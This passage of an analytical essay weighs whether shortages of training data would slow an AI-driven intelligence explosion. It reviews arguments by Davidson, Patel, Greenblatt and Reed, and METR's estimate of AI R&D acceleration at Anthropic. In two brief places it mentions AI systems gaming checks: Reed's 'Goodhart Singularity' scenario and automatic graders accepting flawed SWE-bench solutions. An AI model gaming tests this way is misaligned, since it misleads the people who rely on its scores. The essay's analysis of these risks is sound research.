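Automated researchers could also produce training data in the course of their normal work. Each experiment would give the company a result and a worked example for training the next model, with few extra resources needed beyond those for storing the example and training on it. Davidson's simulation divides all the chips between researchers and training, so it works only if data can be produced this way with almost no additional compute. That is plausible for part of the data. But the next models would learn little from research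 that current models already do reliably, so a company would have to spend additional compute on problems that its models still often fail to solve.

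## Data better than any human could supply

When today's models fail at a problem, their developer can often pay an expert to demonstrate the solution. That stops working once automated researchers are better than any expert. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether the lack of expert demonstrations would prevent an explosion from accelerating. He says he tried hard to find a bottleneck strong enough to do so and came to doubt that one exists.

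### Quantity, quality and coverage

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. If a company lacks quantity, it needs more of the data it already has, such as extra coding tasks of the same difficulty. If it lacks quality, it needs data that demonstrates the same skills to a higher standard, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems. If it lacks coverage, its data is missing a skill. For example, a company might have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one.

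He doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate gains in training efficiency, which means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also use the same dataset in every experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more data. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep multiplying its data in any case, because training on ten times as much text in the same time would require shrinking the network to a tenth of the size.

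One remaining difficulty is that the gains from some innovations depend on scale. Davidson accepts that if progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved. The median would then fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the acceleration would end. He classes this as a compute bottleneck because it would arise however much data a company had. That is reasonable, but it means his optimism about data doesn't settle whether there would be an explosion.

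### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson gives more weight to data quality. He calls the best data that developers can easily obtain from human experts and their work the human-quality ceiling. Below that ceiling, developers improve data by drawing on knowledge and work that already exist. For example, OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, and the start-up Mechanize makes RL environments out of software that people have written.

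Human data contains no examples of performance above the best human level, so to train models past it, AI systems have to construct demonstrations better than any they have seen, and tasks that teach a model to write better software than anyone has written.

Davidson says that the ceiling is a vague concept. An expert can set a problem that no person could solve but that a program can check, and any solution a model finds is already above the ceiling. He expects data quality to keep improving past the ceiling, but with more effort, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

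How much more effort is needed depends on how much past progress relied on human material. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data. As evidence, he cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy training tricks that way, so he thinks catching up would be harder if the tricks mattered most.

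Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the other side in a debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*). He thinks AI research would have gone about as well without the last two doublings of expert data. In his view, RL environments have improved since 2024 mostly because developers learned which ones to build and had AI do much of the building. He guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

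Greenblatt makes a good case that experts' labour isn't the main constraint. But he attributes most of the gains in pretraining data to better filtering and processing of web text, and filtering can only select from what people have already written. Automated researchers could do that work faster, but they would still be limited to that text. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that could help to measure the separate effects of better algorithms and better data. They are training models on the best 2026 data using each year's algorithms since 2019, and on each year's data using the best current algorithms.

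Davidson also suggests checking whether progress has slowed in the many areas where data quality is already close to the ceiling. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small. This is fair evidence about the approach to the ceiling, but weaker evidence about what happens once nobody can supply a better example.

### Thinking longer, then learning the result

Davidson has iterated distillation and amplification in mind as the way to produce data better than any human could supply. Amplification gives a model much more time, or many copies of itself to work with, so that it produces a better answer than it would on its first try. In distillation, the developer trains a successor to give that better answer directly. The successor then gets the extra time or copies, and the process repeats. Expert iteration in board games works this way, with tree search as the amplifier.

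Suppose a model normally spends one minute on a research question, and 100 minutes of thinking produces an answer one step better. The developer uses these better answers as demonstrations to train a successor that reaches the same level in one minute. If 100 minutes is enough for each further step, the thinking time per demonstration stays constant across generations. But if every step takes 20% more thinking than the last, a demonstration takes about 620 minutes after ten generations.

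The precedents don't show which of these to expect in AI research. AlphaGo Zero's search was still finding better moves at the end of training, whereas Bailey and colleagues' loop for proving theorems was levelling off. Both had a perfect check on the final result. A model that thinks about an open research question for 100 minutes may produce a longer argument rather than a better one, and the developer has to be able to tell whether the argument has improved.

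### The paradigm tax

Current models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AIs doing research invent a replacement, no such literature will exist for it, so even if they match humans on existing techniques, they might fall behind on the new one. Davidson calls this loss of ability the paradigm tax.

The argument assumes that when the explosion begins, AI will still need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Davidson dates the beginning to the point where a company would make as much progress with only AI researchers as with only human ones. AI systems could get there despite learning slowly, by being fast, numerous and well read. Patel calculates that someone who encounters 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions.

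Bigger networks learn more from each example, but not nearly enough to close that gap. In the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, a model's avoidable error has one part that shrinks as the network grows and another that shrinks as the data grows. When a developer divides compute optimally between network size and data, the first part is 82% as large as the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first part, so the second could grow by 82% with no loss of performance. The second part is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.28, so the network could match that performance with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten and puts the gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

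Davidson thinks that adding the inventors' write-up to the next model's training data would help much less than it seems, because models didn't master the Transformer from the original paper. A company would need to generate a large and varied body of explanations, code and worked examples, develop training methods that need less data, or improve models' ability to learn while they work. It could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

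Programming languages give a rough measure of how much worse models could perform when training data is scarce. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately strange ones. Python has about 340 times as many public code repositories as Brainfuck, the most common of the five, and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare, in which programs look like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with full documentation and up to five rounds of feedback. Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

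That collapse overstates the tax, because the languages are difficult by design and a human programmer would struggle with them too. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, also found that models could get around the tax. It tested them on four of the languages as agents that could edit files and run code. GPT-5.4, whose best score had been 11.2%, solved nearly everything. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated code in these languages instead of writing it directly.

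Automated researchers could use similar workarounds, since they could write most new techniques in a familiar language. But translating a program is easier than knowing how a new kind of network behaves in training, which settings make it fail and which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI's test with SDPO, a new training method, is closer to that problem. Models fell short even when they had the paper, so reading about the technique evidently didn't make them good at using it.

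### A constant handicap or a growing one

Davidson argues that neither handicap would stop progress from accelerating. In his example for Forethought, AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. A data bottleneck might lengthen the first step to six months and the second to one and a half months. Both steps would take 50% longer, but the second would still take a quarter as long as the first.

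This is correct if the handicap stays proportionally the same. Davidson expects it to, because human data is missing from both steps, so its absence makes neither step harder relative to the other. He also describes a model in which data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already reflect that drag, which stops growing once data passes the ceiling, so the true r would be higher than past data suggest. He leans towards the less favourable view, in which the difficulty begins at the ceiling.

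But he doesn't calculate what would happen if the handicap grew. With an N of 5, each doubling of software takes 87% as long as the last. Suppose the first would take 11 days, and making data adds 50% to that, or 5.5 days. If this percentage grows by a factor g with every doubling, the doubling that comes after n others takes

11 × 0.87^n + 5.5 × (0.87g)^n days

The table adds up these times, leaving out any limit on how good software can get.

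| Growth of the data handicap per doubling | Time for three years of progress (24 doublings) | Time for ten years of progress (80 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 82 days | 85 days |
| 0% (stays at 50%) | 123 days | 127 days |
| 5% | 139 days | 149 days |
| 10% | 166 days | 211 days |
| 15% | 214 days | 525 days |
| 20% | 310 days | 11 years |

The acceleration ends if the handicap grows by about 15% per doubling relative to the rest of the work, because 0.87 × 1.15 is about 1. At that rate, making the data would take 5.5 days for every doubling. Because everything else would become faster, the handicap would still grow more than 65,000-fold relative to the rest of the work over 80 doublings. Davidson's claim that the handicap is the same at every stage therefore requires data production to speed up as much as the rest of research.

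The threshold also depends on N. At an N of 2, the handicap could grow by up to 41% per doubling without ending the acceleration. If r is at its overall median of 1.2, N is 20 and growth of 3.5% per doubling is enough to end it.

Much of the work would probably speed up, because AI systems can write tutorials for a new technique, worked solutions and tests for code, and faster systems would write them faster. The paradigm tax also has an upper limit. If each doubling of software replaced a fifth of what researchers need to know, the share with no human literature would be 20%, 36% and 49% after the first three doublings, and would approach 100%. A tax proportional to that share would rise steeply at first and then flatten out, which fits Davidson's view that data bottlenecks mainly slow the early stages.

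Other data takes time to produce however fast the researchers think. A person has to grade some of the work, and some questions need a large experiment that runs for weeks. More money doesn't make an experiment finish sooner, though Davidson told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way". Better software could shorten the experiment, at least until it became too small to answer the question. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert doubts that improvement on trained tasks necessarily makes models better at designing experiments and building their successors. If it doesn't, each generation would need more data made specifically for research.

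The loss of human writing seems to be a constant or limited handicap, but the handicap from having to learn from slow experiments could grow. Nobody has measured how much of the necessary data must come from such experiments. This matters less for three years of progress, which would fit within one year even with 20% growth. But if slow data added 5.5 days to every doubling, ten years of progress could not happen in one year.

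A temporary rise can also hide acceleration. Different skills will reach the human-quality ceiling at different times, so the slowdown will arrive gradually. If it builds steadily over five doublings until every step takes twice as long, it exactly cancels the acceleration from an N of 5 during that period. An observer would see a steady pace and could wrongly conclude that the feedback loop was too weak to accelerate.

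Overall, Davidson would be surprised if data bottlenecks made an explosion take more than twice as long. In the example above, a constant handicap of 100% would make it take twice as long, as would one that started at 50% and grew by 7% per doubling. He gives no calculation for his estimate, so it is best read as his judgement. He still held in November that data wouldn't stop an explosion, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), an interview with him and his colleague James Tillman.

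### Skills that come only from practice

Tom Reed expects much longer delays. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research programmes and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Better sample efficiency can't replace data that doesn't exist. Collecting the missing data would take months, the first attempt probably wouldn't work, and developers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed thinks these delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

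His example is a plan to have every employee of the chipmaker TSMC record and narrate their work. Those recordings would matter for an intelligence explosion that needed new chips, but a software intelligence explosion uses existing ones. It needs skills that people at AI companies use every day.

Reed's own essay, *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), also weakens the objection as it applies to AI research. Reed argues that for most jobs the internet holds descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it. He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work and an AI company benefits from being its own customer. He mainly disputes the idea that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every other field.

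Even for code, though, he notes that work can pass a check without being good. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

Some parts of research also give models few chances to practice. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the hardest part of AI research to check is probably deciding which large experiments to run when a company gets only a few tries. He expects companies to study smaller versions of those experiments and to train smaller models so that they can complete more rounds. They could also reward a model for the decisions that led to a successful method, or build a new training task around the same problem.

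These are sensible ways to get more feedback from each month of work. They depend on judgement transferring from small experiments to large ones, which Greenblatt expects to go well but not perfectly. Training on completed projects also can't begin until those projects finish.

Reed and Greenblatt also disagree about new paradigms. Reed expects a very good automated researcher to be worst at inventing them. Greenblatt considers machine learning shallow compared with mathematics, and thinks progress in machine learning depends less on deep ideas than on getting many details right. He thinks developers could probably have gotten interesting results by using reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to reason, years before anyone made the method work well. Patel asked why the many people working on reasoning in 2022 hadn't managed it. Greenblatt answered partly that bugs slowed them down, and partly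 that plentiful compute lets researchers succeed even when their settings aren't quite right.

AI labour could solve the first problem. The second is less encouraging for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers would have less compute to make up for their mistakes. Epoch AI's SDPO result also supports Reed's view for now.

Reed's concerns may apply most before AI research is automated. Davidson agrees that a lack of data could significantly delay that automation, especially if companies have to cover the workflow piece by piece. Reed cites Mechanize's account of building environments, in which one engineer spends a week on a single weakness of a leading model. A large company could pay for thousands of such fixes, but it would first have to find the weaknesses, and new ones would appear as the work changed.

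A reader commenting on Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether acceleration is possible at all before AI learns about as efficiently as people do, since research taste has to keep up with the research frontier, where there are never many examples to learn from. The essay contains a partial answer. When AI first matches human researchers overall, people would keep doing the parts of the work for which little data exists. Without people, AI systems would have to make up for poor judgement with constant testing and enormous amounts of thinking. Either arrangement could start the loop. But while people still do those parts, the loop can run only as fast as they work, and if AI does them by brute force, it uses compute that the rest of the research needs.

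## Real-world data beyond AI research

Some sceptics doubt that the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion can run on the data available inside a data centre. Others accept that it might, but think the resulting systems would be bad at most work outside AI research until someone gathered data on that work. A shortage of data on nursing or bricklaying would limit an explosion's effect on the economy, but it wouldn't slow a loop that consists only of AI research.

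### Does the loop need data from outside?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the loop. They think research probably needs both thought and data, and that neither can fully replace the other. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, adding more of only one input eventually stops helping. If thought and experiments were equally important at the start and had an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited thought with a fixed supply of experiments would raise total research input only fivefold.

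But the data in this argument comes from experiments the company runs on its own chips. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the loop is limited by compute rather than by real-world data.

They also argue that research takes a much wider range of abilities than people assume. Of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. They conclude that AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. But medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research, because they handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. And if AI did take over ordinary jobs first, AI companies would collect much of the real-world data before AI research was fully automated, so the explosion would start later but with less left to learn.

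Some skills needed for AI research are hard to practise in a simulation. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives the examples of following open-ended instructions from a customer who has no full specification, and of writing code that stays easy to maintain. An AI company can observe both in its own offices, which is why even Reed makes an exception for coding. The case that the loop itself needs outside data therefore looks weak, though the doubts about other work are harder to answer.

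### Why other work might need its own data

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that AI companies need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories", or step-by-step records of experts doing tasks, in every field they want a model to master. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this need, because a model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. Patel points to job listings in which the data suppliers Mercor and Surge seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write template market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, far more than a trained programmer needs to learn another language.

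This can still be good business, since a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. But it suggests that current models don't pick up new jobs by themselves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them on Excel beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. However, a company could reasonably sell Excel skills now while it works on a better learner.

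Reed thinks a better learner wouldn't be enough, because most jobs leave no record of the work for it to learn from. Models have been trained on plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion and can write convincingly about it, but he finds that Claude doesn't play it very well. Some data can't exist in advance. Nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until it is on sale, and a simulation would have to assume the preferences it was supposed to reveal.

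Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil founded Mechanize to supply some of the missing practice. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), they note that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than GPT-3 did, yet could only play Go because it had trained on nothing else. They expect richer and more varied training environments to let reinforcement learning produce more general skills.

AI companies use Mechanize's environments for training, so its founders gain if customers believe that such environments are the bottleneck. Patel is an angel investor in the company, as he disclosed in the episode notes on Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They may well have founded and funded it because they already held these views, but they aren't disinterested.

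### Self-driving cars

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present their case study of self-driving cars as part of a broader argument that AI is a "normal technology". Narayanan writes in his slides on the subject that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. According to O'Reilly, he doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual slow spread of technology.

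Waymo's cars have been in development for two decades, with painstaking field trials at every stage, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Prospect adds that the work has taken so long in large part because of unusual situations on the road.

An example with invented numbers shows how safety testing limits each round. Suppose human drivers have a serious accident once in a million hours. To be 95% confident that a new system is no worse, a company needs three million hours of driving without a serious accident. A thousand cars on the road for 12 hours a day would take 250 days. Ten thousand cars would take 25 days, but few regulators would allow that many untested cars. A major change to the software could force the company to start again.

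A more efficient learner would need less driving to become good, but just as much to prove that it was safe. The example is therefore better evidence of slow deployment in dangerous jobs than of slow learning. Most office work is different, because a person can check a draft contract before anyone signs it.

Simulation reduces the need for road tests but doesn't replace them. Waymo (2026) uses simulated traffic that reacts to its car's movements, partly to find rare events before its cars meet them on the road. But a company needs real driving data to know whether its simulated drivers behave like real ones. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive says that systems in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering commands don't meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, since years of testing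 are its main advantage over newer rivals.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson agrees that automating the whole economy with today's algorithms would take enormous amounts of data. His answer in the Forethought essay is that nobody would have to use today's algorithms, and it has four steps:

1. Inside the data centre, AI becomes superhuman at AI research and finds a learning method that needs as little data as a person does, or less.
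2. A trained network usually transfers badly to a new field, but a learning method usually transfers well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet AlphaZero's method mastered both.
3. The company develops the method on some digital tasks, tests it on very different ones and on a few real-world tasks, and repeats this until it finds something that works on all of them.
4. AI then needs only about as much experience of each job as a human learner, and companies can collect that in months.

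The first step is plausible but unproven. The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but Davidson isn't sure that training from scratch will achieve it. He puts more hope in models that learn while they work, though he thinks they would need to reason in internal representations instead of words. He also counts on synthetic data and a search for entirely new approaches.

For the second step, he gives two examples besides AlphaZero. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory.

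These examples are famous successes, and the transformer is famous partly because it transferred. A fair comparison would also include all the methods that worked in one field and failed elsewhere. AlphaZero's method has narrow limits because it relies on exact rules like those of a board game, which law and nursing lack. AlphaZero also learned each game from scratch, so its method transferred without needing less data for each new game. Davidson's argument requires the data efficiency to transfer as well.

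The human example is better on this point, since people learn unfamiliar subjects from little data. Patel's essay unintentionally gives Davidson some support here. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins. That is far too little to store the contents of a trained brain, so Patel thinks evolution found something more like good settings and goals for learning. If so, a compact and very general learning method exists. But evolution found it in the physical world and people later applied it to abstract problems, whereas Davidson needs a method found through abstract problems to work in the physical world.

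The third step is his best answer to these doubts, because a company doesn't need most methods to transfer. Suppose only one in 20 of the efficient methods it finds on digital tasks also works in the physical world. Unlike evolution, which never tested for transfer, the company could try 60 independent candidates and, if it can test them properly, have a 95% chance of finding at least one that transfers.

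Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on varied real problems. Davidson allows for some real-world tests, so the two disagree about how many are needed. Physical tests are also slow. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, software from researchers with NVIDIA that runs automated experiments on physical robots, much as AI agents do on computers. If 100 robots each made one attempt a minute, 1.6 million attempts would take 11 days, but they would take almost two years if each attempt took an hour.

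### Evidence from coding and mathematics

Both sides agree that models still transfer their training poorly to other kinds of tasks. Davidson calls generalisation from reinforcement learning fairly limited, and Reed has seen no compelling evidence that it produces broad skills. In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert says it is unclear which tasks models will master in 2026 beyond coding and using a computer through typed commands. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they did better at coding than at open-ended tasks, which is consistent with limited transfer.

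Some skills transfer between neighbouring fields. In the Absolute Zero experiments, practice on programming puzzles mostly improved a model's maths. But maths and code both have exact answers, so this is weak evidence about jobs that don't.

Microsoft's researchers applied the usual methods of reinforcement learning to office software. They built twelve simulated worlds in which a model practises using a computer, two of which cover only single controls such as date pickers. Training on all twelve nearly doubled the score of a model with 9 billion weights. As Davidson would predict, a general approach to training worked on a new kind of task. But the researchers still had to fill the worlds with realistic data and reproduce how each application behaves, which fits Reed and Patel's view.

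Davidson's main claim is about learning methods that don't exist yet, so none of this tests it. A better test would be to develop a method on code and maths alone, then measure how many real examples it needs to learn accounting software, compared with older methods. If that number fell as much as it had for code, sceptics would have much less reason to doubt him.

### A thousand people for four months

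Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience (exactly, 1,000 × 4/12 = 333 person-years). Whether that is enough depends almost entirely on how efficiently the AI learns. The table is for a job that takes a person five years to learn.

| Experience AI needs, compared with a person | Person-years of recordings | People recording for four months |
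|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 | 15 |
| 10 times as much | 50 | 150 |
| 67 times as much | 333 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| A million times as much | 5 million | 15 million |

The plan would provide far more data than a learner as efficient as a person would need, but far too little for today's algorithms, which Patel estimates are thousands to millions of times less efficient.

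If 300 years of experience are recorded in four-month pieces, even an efficient learner can't see anything longer than four months from start to finish. If each person manages building projects that last two years, the recordings will show about 167 projects starting and about 167 others finishing, but none in full. A model could watch a decision or its consequences, but often not both. Old records would help where companies have kept them. In medicine, consequences can take far longer to appear, and Transformer suggests that AI might need 60 years to learn which drugs slow ageing.

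The recordings would also contain few or no examples of rare events. An event that happens once in a 40-year career would appear about eight times, while one that happens once in 1,000 person-years would have a 72% chance of not appearing at all. These events are a large part of why flying a plane or giving anaesthesia requires an expert.

A camera also records what people do but not why. It can show a doctor looking at a scan and ordering a test, but not what she noticed or which other tests she rejected. Besiroglu and his co-founders consider this unspoken knowledge the main bottleneck to further progress. Asking people to narrate their work would capture some of it. But recordings don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, so a model trained on them would probably need supervised practice too. Davidson accepts something similar for highly specific roles, where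 AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does.

One round of recording may not be enough either, as Reed warned in his example of the chipmaker TSMC. If each round took four months of recording and two months of training and assessment, three rounds would take a year and a half. Davidson's estimate covers only one round and assumes that "the whole world worked together".

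### Would companies share their data?

Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share their data than about how long the data takes to record. A company's private data often keeps it ahead of its competitors, and if it gives that data to an AI developer, those competitors can buy the resulting AI. He notes that AI developers today win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

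He expects money to overcome this in many cases. Suppose a company's private knowledge is worth $1 billion to it in future profits, but an AI trained on that knowledge would create $3 billion of value elsewhere. Any price between those amounts leaves both sides better off. The developer could pay in its own shares.

Bargaining gets harder when a developer needs data from several companies. If it needed ten datasets worth $15 billion together, it could afford to pay each owner $1 billion, but there would be no deal if every owner held out for $2 billion. This matters much less when the datasets are interchangeable. Thousands of firms do ordinary bookkeeping, so a developer can buy from those that ask for less. Holding out is therefore more of a threat in chip manufacturing than in accounting. Reed thinks the owners of data have much more power than they realise, and urges them to use it.

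Davidson's more convincing solution is an exclusive deal, in which the developer trains an AI on one company's data and deploys that AI only at that company. The company keeps its advantage, but the AI learns from fewer people. A firm with 50 accountants would produce about 17 person-years of recordings in four months, which is enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person but not for one that needs ten times as much data.

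Even then, companies might not trust the developer, employees might refuse to train their replacements, and privacy law might get in the way. Davidson replies that once one company in a competitive industry has adopted AI, the others can't hold out for long. He guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

The guess leaves out industries with little competition, which would include many hospitals and most of government, and an AI that has learned a job may still not be allowed to do it. If the efficient learner exists, a year seems possible for office work with quick feedback, but too short for work where dangers are rare or results take years to appear.

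### A narrow explosion

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities, C₁, feed back into AI research, so that research could accelerate while most other abilities lagged. The condition for acceleration is the same as before, with C₁ in place of C. Broad capabilities, C₂, can stagnate without slowing the growth of algorithmic efficiency, A.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving them. C₂ grows at a rate of ε(C₂, A), its elasticity with respect to A, times the growth rate of A. If ε(C₂, A) falls as A rises, it can cancel the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term for how quickly it changes, which they call a superelasticity:

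ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A)/d log A > 1

Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2, so that algorithmic progress becomes 15% faster with each doubling of A. If the response of broad capabilities falls by more than 13% per doubling, their improvement slows even as algorithmic progress speeds up. If it falls by 20% per doubling, then after ten doublings algorithms would be improving at four times their original pace and broad capabilities at 43% of theirs.

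A lack of data on other jobs could reduce how much capabilities respond to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. But their best guess from the Epoch Capabilities Index is that the response stays about constant. This is only weak evidence against a narrow explosion, because the index's benchmarks favour work that is easy to score.

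Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow explosion to extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. Davidson expects companies to train their automated researchers on hacking as well, because those skills carry over to AI research. The resulting system could be better than any person at finding security flaws but unable to run a factory. It could be dangerous well before it had much effect on economic output, so economic statistics would be a poor warning.

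Reed describes a worse outcome for the developers, a "Goodhart Singularity", named after the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In his scenario, AI systems score higher on the tests available in the data centre without a matching rise in ability anywhere else. The narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, by contrast, are real, because the loop continues only if they produce better algorithms.

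Narrowness would eventually limit AI progress too. As software approached the best that existing chips allow, further progress would depend on making more chips. That requires factory skills, and an AI company has no data of its own on those skills.

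## Measured speed-ups at AI companies

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, so if this feedback loop is strengthening, progress should speed up. That has apparently happened at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It is much less clear which kinds of improvement produced the speed-up, or whether data and training time are limiting it.

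### An outside look at Anthropic

METR had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic.

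The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Method | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judges the speed-up on well-specified tasks to be roughly 2x, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. It suggests two reasons for the lower result with all developers included: the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

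Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a similar speed-up of 1.97 on a separate indicator, using figures from a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2".

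Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which bear most directly on data and retraining. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

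### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the rise.

Compute for experiments is another matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

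(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and chips doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. One could still credit AI with making the extra chips worth buying. But the distinction between gains from labour and gains from chips matters for a software intelligence explosion, because the company would have no extra chips to add.

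Direct measures of automation have risen even faster than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 35% faster. The remaining speed-up needed to double the pace of progress would have to come from AI's help with work that people still direct, or from other inputs. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

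Human attention may be the more immediate constraint. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

OpenAI reports similar figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, and a record number of experiments per researcher. But the company's compute had grown too, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

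### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace by adding chips and staff as well as AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without such additions, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point raises it by about 9%.

One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Based on past models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15%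 per point (ln 2/4.5).

The 9% comes from a staff survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not established any speed-up. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only 48%.

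Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
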